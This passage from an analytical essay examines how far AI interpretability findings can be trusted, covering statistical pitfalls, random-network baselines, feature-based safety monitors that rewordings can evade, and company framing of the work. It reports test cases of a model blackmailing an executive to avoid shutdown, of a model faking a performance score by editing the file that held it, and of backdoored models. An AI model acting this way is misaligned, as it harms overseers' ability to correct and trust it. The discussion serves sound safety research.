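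Cammarata's 90% therefore belongs near the bottom of the ladder, and it can't serve as q in the formula for a search that finds nothing. Using it as q, with d still at 80%, would lower a 10% suspicion to 3.0%. That drop would be unjustified, because a neuron can have one clear function without anyone having checked whether it contributes to something dangerous, and a dangerous plan could involve many neurons whose individual functions are harmless.

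Cammarata and Hilton still disagree about how much easier clear neurons make everything else. Cammarata thinks the outlook may be far better than he had feared, though he has since said that the news is not a full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, calls the most optimistic view, that clear neurons could be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative. That seems right, because the evidence that individual neurons are clearer than researchers believed is fairly good but so far supports few conclusions about whole models.

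### What a narrow claim needs

Not every use of interpretability requires the highest level of understanding. For example, the simple detector that picked out the 2024 prompts in the model trained to insert vulnerabilities needs only a reliable correlation to serve as an alarm for that trigger. A developer should still test it on new prompts like those the model will receive. Good results would support the claim that the detector catches this trigger, but not the claim that the model has no other triggers.

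Engineers can also repair a specific fault without understanding the whole model. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical web service whose model reveals an administrator's password whenever a certain prefix comes before the request. Engineers scramble the model's internal representation of that prompt, then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings the password back. They edit that layer's weights so that the model stops instead of answering. To support the claim that the prefix no longer works, they can try it and many variations of it. They would also need to check the model's other abilities, because early editing methods often damaged them.

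In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and six colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. Barez and colleagues go further and suggest that partial understanding, together with robust behavioural safeguards, may already be enough for general AI services, except in high-stakes uses.

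## Findings that look right and are wrong

False confidence can begin with researchers. Before a company announces that it has explained a behaviour, someone has to look at a feature or a circuit and decide that the explanation is right, and even careful people sometimes get this wrong. The best-known warning about this kind of mistake comes from neuroscience.

### A dead salmon in a scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. The scanner measures a signal from small blocks of space called voxels. The team tested each of 8,064 voxels separately for a stronger signal while a photograph was on the screen than during rest. They counted a voxel as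 active if random noise would produce so large a difference in fewer than one test in 1,000. Sixteen voxels passed, and several formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

The team had deliberately made the multiple-comparisons error by judging each test as if it were the only one. With 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001, noise alone should produce about eight hits. Neighbouring voxels also have similar readings, so false hits come in clumps, and sixteen hits is not surprising. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold.

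The salmon team compared scans taken while the fish was shown photographs with scans taken at rest. They did not compare one emotion with another, so even in a living salmon, the result would have shown only that the brain responded to pictures. Yet people often retell the story as a scan that found social emotion in a dead fish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Maxime Méloux and others, describes the voxels as "predictive of social emotions". Statistical correction can't fix this second mistake, because the scan didn't measure emotion.

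Many neuroscientists were making the first mistake in their own studies. In a later journal version of the salmon study, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 67 of 260 brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 researchers had corrected for them. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how people think about corrections in brain imaging.

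The same arithmetic applies to a search through a model's features. Suppose researchers test 10,000 features to see which are more active on deceptive text than on honest text, again with a threshold of 0.001. If no feature has anything to do with deception, they should still expect

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

hits. If five features really do respond to deception and the test catches all of them, the researchers will have a list of about fifteen, and two-thirds of it will be noise. With 30 million features, as in the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, they should expect 30,000 false hits.

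The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each of the 10,000 features would have to pass at 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or 0.000005. This is easy to calculate if the number of tests is known. Someone who browses through features until one seems to be about deception has also made many comparisons, but hasn't counted them.

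### Saliency maps of networks that had learned nothing

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's classification. In 2018, researchers often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a map can look sensible without reflecting what the network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output end, and redrew the maps as they went. A map that explains what the network has learned should change completely once all the weights are random.

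Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed this test. The maps from two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. Some methods, such as integrated gradients, were harder to judge. Integrated gradients in effect multiplies a measure of the network's sensitivity by the image itself, so the image shows through. In the map for a picture of a bird, the record of which pixels counted for or against the answer became meaningless almost at once. But the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks had lost their weights, so anyone judging by eye would probably have accepted the map.

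Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels and could only guess on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in a test image. An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network, produced pictures very similar to those from some saliency methods. People expect a bird's outline to matter when a network recognises a bird, so, the researchers warn, they may mistake a drawing of the outline for an explanation.

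Guided Backpropagation later passed a similar test to the one it had failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes this test, which used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. When a photograph has only one object, a map of the edges may look much like a map of what matters to the network. A method that fails a randomisation test may therefore still work on other data.

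### Interpretable features from random networks

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of features, have had similar problems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a language model wrote a label for each feature after reading the texts that most activated it. The language model then read texts with some words marked and had to judge, from the label alone, which marked words activated the feature.

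In many settings, the labels for the random networks did about as well as the labels for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the test wasn't simply too easy.

One feature from an untrained network was active on the word "papers". According to its label, the word often refers to written documents, such as academic papers and court documents. But the text that activated the feature most strongly was about abrasive papers used for sanding. The language model that wrote the label had described a concept, when the feature only tracked a word. A feature can track a word without any learning because the same word always enters a network as the same list of numbers, and random layers seem to preserve much of what distinguishes that list from others.

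Heap and colleagues found that the trained and random networks differed in how many different words activated each feature. The random networks produced mostly single-word features, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still fitted their labels well. The autoencoders therefore seem to pick up something that the models learned, but the average label score doesn't show it. So a developer who announced that 90% of its model's features had accurate labels would have said little about what the model had learned.

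*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers froze some of an autoencoder's parameters at random values instead of training them. When they used five features at a time to detect a concept, the frozen versions scored within 3–8% of fully trained ones. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the model's own concepts.

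### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a general lesson from such cases. Méloux and the other authors argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the measured effect of a drug in a clinical trial. It should come with a statement of uncertainty, and researchers should test it against specific alternatives. The most basic alternative is that the network learned nothing relevant. To test for this, researchers run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights and calculate

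p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If 20 random copies all score worse than the real network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The authors tried this on three kinds of probe, each time with 100 random copies. The first kind read the activations of BERT, an older language model, and classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none were statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

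The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. It explained about 45% of the variation before the names had passed through any layer, and about 38% after they had passed through layers with random weights. The probe did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, which supports the claim that this model represents geography, but much of the information was present before the first layer.

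If a sentiment probe does no better on a trained model than on one with random layers, it gives no good evidence that the model computes sentiment. This doesn't show that the information is missing. A film review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and a probe may be able to pick up the word after it has passed through random layers. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have concluded from its high accuracy that the model computes sentiment.

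### Several explanations that fit

Random copies can't help when a network has learned something and several explanations fit it equally well. In a tiny example from the same position paper, a network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that every output is still correct, and concludes that A is the circuit. Another switches off A and concludes that B is. Both explanations reproduce all of the network's behaviour, and they are equally simple.

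A further experiment shows that the full explanation has to include both A and B. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which could not happen if B were the whole circuit. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A as the whole circuit in the same way. If the output were a harmful action, a developer who trusted the first researcher and disabled only A would not have prevented it.

Such ambiguity is common in small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects. This can also happen with explanations that researchers publish in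 good faith, as it did with the rival accounts of how networks learn group operations. In a large model, nobody can list all the candidates or know in advance which experiment would distinguish between them.

### When the wording changes

An explanation may also hold for one sentence but fail for a rewording of that sentence. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff (*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*) published what they believe are the first formal guarantees for interpretability on large language models. They studied replacement networks, the stand-ins from which researchers read features, including both sparse autoencoders and substitutes for the perceptron layers.

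The researchers' opening example is a request to describe how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. In a small Gemma model, four of the eight strongest features on the word "culture" were related to biology. The researchers considered small wording changes, such as "somebody" for "someone", and found a case where all four biology features dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have let the request through.

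However, they found this case by searching over activations, not by just feeding in the reworded sentence. They recorded the activations that different wordings produced, drew a box around them, and searched inside the box for the point that would suppress the biological features most. That point may not match any sentence a person could write. They used the same kind of search to measure how many of a word's 20 strongest features survive. The average worst case was roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 when the box covered single-word changes, depending on the model and the replacement network, and roughly 5 to 14 when it covered full paraphrases.

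The formal part of the work uses a verifier to prove an upper bound on the gap between the replacement's output and the original's anywhere in the box. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on the largest gap. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, both bounds rose in the later layers, so the replacement does get worse there, and the rise isn't just the result of a loose upper bound.

These results concern the worst point in a box, not a typical paraphrase. Each layer has its own box, so there is no guarantee yet for a whole model. The main results are for GPT-2, and the researchers deliberately chose words with many meanings. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-word changes, and a faithful set of features should change when the model's computation does. Retraining a replacement network cut the proven limit on the gap by about 90%, but the researchers could still guarantee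 the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2's fragility.

The work is good evidence against trusting a monitor tested on only one wording. It doesn't show how often an ordinary change of wording would make such a monitor fail, which is what a developer would most want to know.

### Why mistaken explanations persuade

Selecting successful results makes explanations look more reliable than they are. The published graphs of Haiku were success cases, so a reader who remembers only those will overestimate the method. Researchers can fool themselves in the same way if they try several layers, prompts and settings and keep only the version that works. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of producing a false result, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

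Labels add to the problem because whoever writes them is looking for a common theme, and almost any set of texts has one. The labeller also has little reason to say that the feature means nothing. A label in plain English then sounds like a discovery about the model, even if it mostly describes the texts.

Once an explanation fits, researchers may have no reason to check it again. A researcher who thinks A is the whole circuit will never see a wrong output on ordinary inputs. They would have to imagine B first and then design an experiment to look for it.

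### What the usual checks catch

Defenders of interpretability can reply, largely correctly, that researchers found these errors themselves and already have good ways to catch them. Comparison with random networks exposed the errors in the sentiment probe and the "papers" feature. Such comparisons can take little compute, since a basic test needs only twenty random copies and no retraining of the model. Interventions are often more convincing, since a chance pattern would very rarely produce a result as specific as Haiku's switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from formal testing, because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses. None of these experiments shows what share of published findings are wrong.

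Comparing a network with random ones can show that it learned something relevant, but it may not have learned the concept the probe is meant to detect. A probe for deception might really detect fiction if most of the deceptive examples in its training data came from stories. It would still do better on the trained network than on copies of the network with random weights, because recognising fiction takes learning, but it would miss a model that lied in a business email.

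Interventions can mislead in different ways. If a model has a backup pathway, removing an important part may change nothing, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the part doesn't matter. Two incompatible explanations can both do well at predicting what happens when researchers swap activations between inputs. With a flexible enough method of matching an algorithm to a network's activations, researchers can find a match even in a random network. An intervention also tests only the inputs that researchers tried, so it can't support claims higher on the ladder.

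These checks mostly guard against false positives. A developer who says that a search found no sign of deception may instead have missed a real one, and a stricter threshold makes that more likely. In the search through 10,000 features, a threshold of 0.001 leaves about ten false leads, which researchers can follow up with interventions. The corrected threshold of 0.000005 would remove nearly all of them, but it might also remove a weak feature that was involved in deception.

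## Microscopes, MRI scans and biology: how companies describe the work

Researchers know about these errors and can allow for them. Most other people never see the checks, and they learn about interpretability through comparisons with instruments and sciences they trust. When an AI company calls its method a microscope, the method gains some of the trust people have in microscopes. Whether the comparison misleads anyone depends on how much of what makes a microscope reliable is also true of the method.

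### The microscope

In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues compared their tools to the microscope, which let scientists see cells for the first time. A real microscope has a known resolution. An ordinary light microscope can't separate two points closer together than about 200 nanometres, so biologists know in advance that it won't show most viruses. They can also check its magnification with a slide marked with a ruled scale. Microscopes can still mislead. From the 1950s, biologists using electron microscopes described mesosomes, folded pouches in the membranes of bacteria, and took about two decades to conclude that these were damage from the chemicals they used to prepare the samples.

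A light microscope is known to blur details smaller than about 200 nanometres, but researchers can't say in advance what kind of mechanism an attribution graph will miss. The graph's error nodes mark only some of the gaps. The graph also describes a replacement model, whereas a microscope shows the specimen itself. However, interpretability researchers can change one internal part of a model, run exactly the same input again and see what happens, which few microscopists can do with a specimen.

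Lindsey and colleagues used the comparison partly to admit weakness. They wrote that their tools, like any microscope, are limited in what they can see, and in the next sentence said that they got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. That seems a fair use of the metaphor, since nobody expects a microscope to certify that an animal is healthy.

### The MRI scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal of an "MRI for AI" precise enough to reveal a model's inner workings fully. Developers would scan a model, treat any problems they found and scan it again, as a doctor might. Amodei said he would bet strongly on reaching this point within five to ten years. He also set a nearer goal for Anthropic, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

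An MRI scanner images the whole of the chosen body part at a resolution of around a millimetre. Radiologists have seen many healthy and diseased patients, and a biopsy or an operation often shows whether they read a scan correctly, so doctors can measure how often scans are wrong. In PROMIS, a British trial published in 2017, doctors scanned 576 men with suspected prostate cancer and then took biopsies every 5 mm through the prostate, whatever the scan had shown. The scan flagged 93% of the men who had significant cancer and 59% of the men who didn't.

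Nobody has comparable figures for interpretability. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

To measure error rates, researchers need models whose problems they already know, and they have a few. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams worked out what it was, some with the help of interpretability tools. Lindsey and coauthors examined another such model, which colleagues had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. One feature linked to those biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried. When they kept the same questions and statements but removed the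 dialogue format, it was active in only one.

Suppressing such features weakened the biased behaviour in all three examples the researchers describe. But even though the researchers knew the diagnosis, these obvious features accounted for much more of the behaviour in one example than in another. One bias favoured poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself, and suppressing the features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. Another favoured chocolate in recipes. Suppressing the features changed the model's choice of the best ingredient for soup from chocolate to vegetables, but most of the push towards chocolate had come through pathways that didn't involve those features.

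Models with planted faults are more like the test objects that hospital technicians use to check a scanner than like patients. A fault that arises by itself in training may look different inside the model. Unlike a tumour, a model could also learn to avoid detection. Amodei advises developers to be very hesitant to train a model directly on what their interpretability tools find, because the tools would then no longer be an independent check.

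In fairness to Amodei, the MRI was mostly an aspiration. He called the practice so undeveloped that it made no sense for governments to require it. But in one passage he wrote that "the MRI of interpretability" can help to refine interventions, as if the machine already existed. A hurried reader could easily take the goal for the present state of the art. (The same reader may not know that brain scanning has had troubles of its own, including the dead salmon.)

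### Biology

The word "biology" comes from the title of the Haiku study. Lindsey and colleagues argue that evolution and training are both fairly simple processes that produce very intricate mechanisms, and that researchers may have to describe many of these mechanisms before finding a good theory. The comparison explains well why models are hard to understand.

Interpretability researchers, however, have no unit as settled as the cell is in biology, as the argument over Cammarata's neurons shows. Lindsey and colleagues themselves warn against taking the analogy between cells and features too literally, because the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. A result in mice is also some evidence about people, partly because the two share ancestors. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that mechanisms like Haiku's exist beyond their examples but say they can't guarantee it. Nobody outside Anthropic can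 obtain Haiku's weights to check a result, the way a biologist can order the same strain of mouse.

Amodei points out that data is much easier to collect on artificial networks than on biological ones, which gives interpretability one advantage over neuroscience.

### The mind

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers went further and compared part of a model to the conscious part of a mind. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), draws on global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the rest of the brain.

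To look for something similar, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a tiny change to the activation at one layer would change the activation at the final layer, for the same token and for later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over many positions in a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change at the final layer ÷ tiny change at this layer)

Each layer has its own large matrix, J. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the step the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for possible next tokens. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. They use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few of these word patterns can describe.

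Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes the main experiments. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list included "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made Claude misname the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So some of Claude's answers depend on the J-space, while more automatic tasks bypass it.

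Neuroscientists can't easily make swaps like these in people. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, called the swaps an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscience." Their response was one of three that Anthropic invited and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

The lens shows much less than the comparison with a mind suggests. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and in roughly the first third of the layers the word lists are mostly noise. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues add that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and that they can't make sense of some lists.

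### Paper, company and press

The table sets what researchers wrote in two papers beside Anthropic's publicity and the accounts of outsiders. Willison (2025) reported the Haiku study on a link blog. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) is a news report on the workspace paper, and Mowshowitz, in *No Space Like J-Space*, reviewed the paper and collected reactions to it. The law firm Paul, Weiss discussed it in a podcast, *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*

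| Subject | Research paper | Anthropic's publicity | Outside account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following Haiku's reasoning, 2025 | Graphs "partially trace" the steps | Headline: "Tracing the thoughts of a large language model" | Willison: graphs can "trace" the steps |
| Finding hidden plans, 2026 | The lens is useful, but the researchers don't claim it is sufficient | Video: "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us" | Axios: Anthropic suggests the J-space could be key to detecting scheming |
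| Noticing a forbidden thought, 2026 | A tentative and more speculative interpretation | Claude "seems to notice when its control fails" | A post quoted by Mowshowitz: Claude will realise it had the thought, then think "damn" |
| Consciousness, 2026 | No position on subjective experience | The J-space "appears to support the functions associated with conscious access" | Paul, Weiss: perhaps a precondition for consciousness |

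In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that attribution graphs let them "partially trace the chain of intermediate steps" from a prompt to a response. The version that Willison quotes is the same but omits "partially". A month after the study appeared, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could already use circuits to see how a model plans its rhymes. He acknowledged that the company had found only a small number of circuits, but didn't mention that the researchers had found planning features in only about half of the poems. His account of the Dallas question also left out the direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

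The forbidden thought comes from an experiment in which Claude was told to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept tended to appear in the J-space anyway. "Damn" and words beginning with "fail" also appeared, each in over 80% of trials, compared with 30% or fewer in the same model before it was trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues call this a possible trace of self-monitoring, but point out that the instruction alone might trigger the words, whether or not Claude has failed to follow it. Anthropic's summary kept some of the hedging but left out that alternative explanation, and the social media post left out both.

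Companies sometimes express more certainty than the journalists covering them. Axios told readers near the top that Anthropic hadn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything, and its line about detecting scheming was more guarded than the company's video. But Axios also called the J-space "a separate area", which wrongly suggests that part of Claude is set aside for it. Dehaene and Naccache explain that the J-space is a set of patterns in the same units that carry everything else.

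Anthropic also wrote in its summary that people can now distinguish the decisions Claude has made deliberately from those that happened automatically. But Gurnee and colleagues write that this distinction is unclear for many tasks of practical interest, and that they can't predict whether a given computation will use the J-space. A regulator who read only the summary might reasonably think that finding no sign of deception in the J-space rules out deliberate deception. The researchers don't claim this, and they warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic if training reinforced it enough.

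### The dispute over consciousness

Axios counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the workspace paper. Readers can't conclude much from that count, because the researchers define their term. They use "access consciousness" to mean that a system can report a piece of information, reason with it and use it to control what it does. Whether the system experiences anything is a separate question. But this distinction tends to get lost when other people describe the work. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, opens by remarking that this time the headlines say Anthropic found consciousness.

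The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objected to the science as well as the publicity. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), he argues that the test is close to circular. Scientists usually rely on a person's own report to decide whether that person is conscious of something. The Jacobian lens finds whatever a model is disposed to report. If consciousness just means being available for report, the theory's prediction and the evidence for it come from the same source, so the evidence can't contradict the prediction.

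The swaps are a partial answer. If a word pattern only tracked Claude's reasoning without affecting it, as a scoreboard tracks a game, replacing "spider" with "ant" would have changed nothing. The lens alone doesn't guarantee that sayable patterns will drive silent reasoning, or that Claude will keep writing Spanish when those patterns change. Hoel would reply that anything a system can report is naturally available for reasoning too. That makes the results less surprising as evidence of consciousness, but they are still informative about Claude.

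Hoel also questions the evidence for a distinct workspace. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the layers appeared to fall into three sharp blocks, which Gurnee and colleagues compared to sensing, the workspace and action. When someone ran Anthropic's public code on a range of open models, the sharp blocks didn't appear. Hoel cautions that this wasn't an exact replication, and says Anthropic hasn't released enough detail for one. The researchers themselves describe the boundary between the workspace and the final layers as "somewhat post-hoc", and report that the transition is more gradual in some models.

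The invited experts disagreed about how much the paper establishes. Dehaene and Naccache called it a landmark. Their theory was the most favorable to the paper, since they hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entering a global workspace, but they still listed important differences between Claude and a brain. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two colleagues, who study the possible consciousness of AI systems, accepted that some of Claude's representations are specially accessible but considered the case for a workspace inconclusive. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the workspace hypothesis had led to some useful predictions about the lens, but cautioned that it's easy to read too much into such results afterwards. He considered the analogy the least interesting claim in the paper.

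Long praised the research but criticized the publicity. In posts that Mowshowitz reproduces, Long complains that Anthropic's communications, as distinct from its researchers, present the main doubt as a philosophical one about whether any experiment could show that a machine has feelings. Most of the reviewers' objections were more ordinary ones about what the J-space does. The complaint is a little harsh, since Anthropic's summary lists several differences from the brain and calls the lens imperfect. But it is right about the effect, because a company that modestly declines to say whether its model has feelings can leave readers with the impression that the other questions about the model are settled.

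### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic had to be more guarded with potential investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the company's prospectus, made public in October 2026, describe threats to the business. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result."

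Interpretability seems to have little or no place in Anthropic's S-1. Nolan's account of the risks from misaligned models doesn't mention it. Mowshowitz picked out ten main points in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), none of them about interpretability. He thinks the company plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as a prosaic matter.

The prospectus warning contrasts sharply with Amodei's aim of detecting most problems by 2027. But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that something may happen isn't a forecast. Still, an investor who read the warning would think less of the company's interpretability tools than someone who had watched the J-space video.

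### Can an outsider judge a circuit?

Some critics think that non-experts cannot check interpretability results, however carefully companies word them. In one Anthropic test, Claude, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. A lay reader can look at the emails and Claude's reply, and judge whether the reply amounts to blackmail and whether the situation was realistic. If Anthropic instead published a circuit for blackmail, the same reader would have to trust the company's account of what the circuit does, and could not correct researchers who had honestly misinterpreted it.

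In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed J-space patterns such as "fake" and "fictional". Claude remarked that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or about 7%. A reader who fully understood the original test could still have found its result too reassuring. The second result also needs caution, because Nanda expects errors in the lens to matter more when researchers alter a model than when they only read it.

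Defenders can also point out that many experiments on a model's internals produce behaviour that non-experts can check. Readers don't need to follow the mathematics to know that "Sacramento" is the capital of California or that an ant has six legs. Other researchers should often be able to expose a false but plausible finding by trying the method on smaller models, which are cheap to train and study. Experts can also check claims on the public's behalf, as Nanda's team did when it reproduced the core claims of the workspace paper on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Anthropic chose the commentators, but Nanda works for a competitor.

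These answers work for methods but not for claims about Claude itself, since outsiders can't repeat the altered blackmail runs without Anthropic's help.

The J-space may make the problem worse, since its word lists look easy for anyone to read. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model faked a performance score by editing the file that held it, and "manipulation" appeared in the J-space as the model typed the false figures. Anthropic presents this as the lens revealing the model's intentions, but "manipulation" can also be a neutral word for processing data, and readers can't tell from the word alone which sense applied. Nanda expects many false positives from the lens, some from the method and some from people misinterpreting it.

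### In defence of the metaphors

Metaphors help companies explain this work to the public, since hardly anyone would learn anything from a description of averaged Jacobians. They can also help the research. Gurnee and colleagues took their list of experiments largely from workspace theory, and Dehaene and Naccache proposed more, such as testing whether a faint image enters the J-space suddenly or gradually. While the two were still writing, Anthropic's team added analyses on related questions. The team found that when the evidence was ambiguous, early layers kept both possibilities, while the J-space soon held only one.

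Metaphors can also help attract researchers. Amodei addressed his essay partly to scientists who might join the field, especially neuroscientists, because he thought AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He also hoped interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions. These goals give the company a reason to prefer a flattering comparison, though they don't make the MRI comparison dishonest.

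The companies' candour is the best point in their favour. In the essay that popularised "MRI for AI", Amodei also wrote that developers don't understand how their own systems work and that people are right to be alarmed, so it would be odd to accuse him of hiding the problem. But a headline has room for "MRI for AI" and not for the 3% figure.

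## Whether explanations make expert users overconfident

A flattering comparison does little harm if the people who hear it discount it. Researchers have run many experiments on a closely related matter, which is how people treat an AI system's output when it comes with an explanation. Their main worry is overreliance, or following a model's output when it is wrong. (Rejecting an output that is right is underreliance.)

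An experiment can show that explanations cause overreliance only if the model is sometimes wrong and a comparison group sees the same outputs without the explanations. Some of the best-known studies lack one or the other. The choice of participants also matters, because someone paid $2.50 to estimate apartment prices online may behave differently from a doctor, or from an engineer deciding whether to release a model.

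### Data scientists

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), came closest to testing developers. They gave a model to 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. The model used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They built the exercise around six common problems with data and models. For one, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions spike at that age.

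Each participant used one of two popular tools. One plots how each input, such as age, affects a fairly simple model's predictions. The other, SHAP, scores how much each input contributed to a more complex model's prediction. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed that something was wrong with the ages. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

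Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score meant in the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other kinds of chart.

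Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer, and people who read the charts more accurately, gave lower deployment ratings. They also tended to be less confident that the model was reasonable, but that correlation was weak (−0.27 for experience). The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. One participant with four years' experience saw no red flags in the rearranged charts.

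The study is good evidence that data scientists can overrate their grasp of an interpretability tool. It can't show that the tools raised anyone's trust in the model, because no one worked without a tool. A smaller study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), was a little more encouraging. Most of its ten practitioners successfully used a tool to answer questions about a model, although they struggled with background concepts such as how common each outcome was to begin with.

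### Law students and a biased model

In Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 law students who knew at least something about bail decided whether they trusted a model enough to deploy it for bail decisions. The model used race and gender, which the students had said it should not use. Some students saw the model's actual rules. The others saw one of three simplified sets of rules, each of which matched the model's answer in 97–99% of cases.

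Only 9.1% of the students who saw the model's actual rules would have deployed it. Among those who saw simplified rules that left out race and gender but included past jail terms and missed court dates, which the students wanted to see, 88% would have. The figure was still 70% when the simplified rules left out all four factors, but 10% when they included all four.

Rules that never mention race can match the predictions of a model that uses race, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can be perfect. Suppose two inputs, A and B, always have the same value. If the model uses only A and the explanation uses only B, the two will agree on every case, and a reader who objects to A will see nothing wrong.

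Each group had only about ten students, but a gap of nearly 80 points is unlikely to be chance. The researchers designed the explanations to mislead, so the figures measure how much a bad explanation can change people's trust, not how often an honest one does. For partial interpretability results, the 70% is probably the more worrying figure, because those rules only left out what the students would have objected to and added nothing they were hoping for. When six other participants could ask how the model treated different races and genders, only one trusted it.

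### Clinicians

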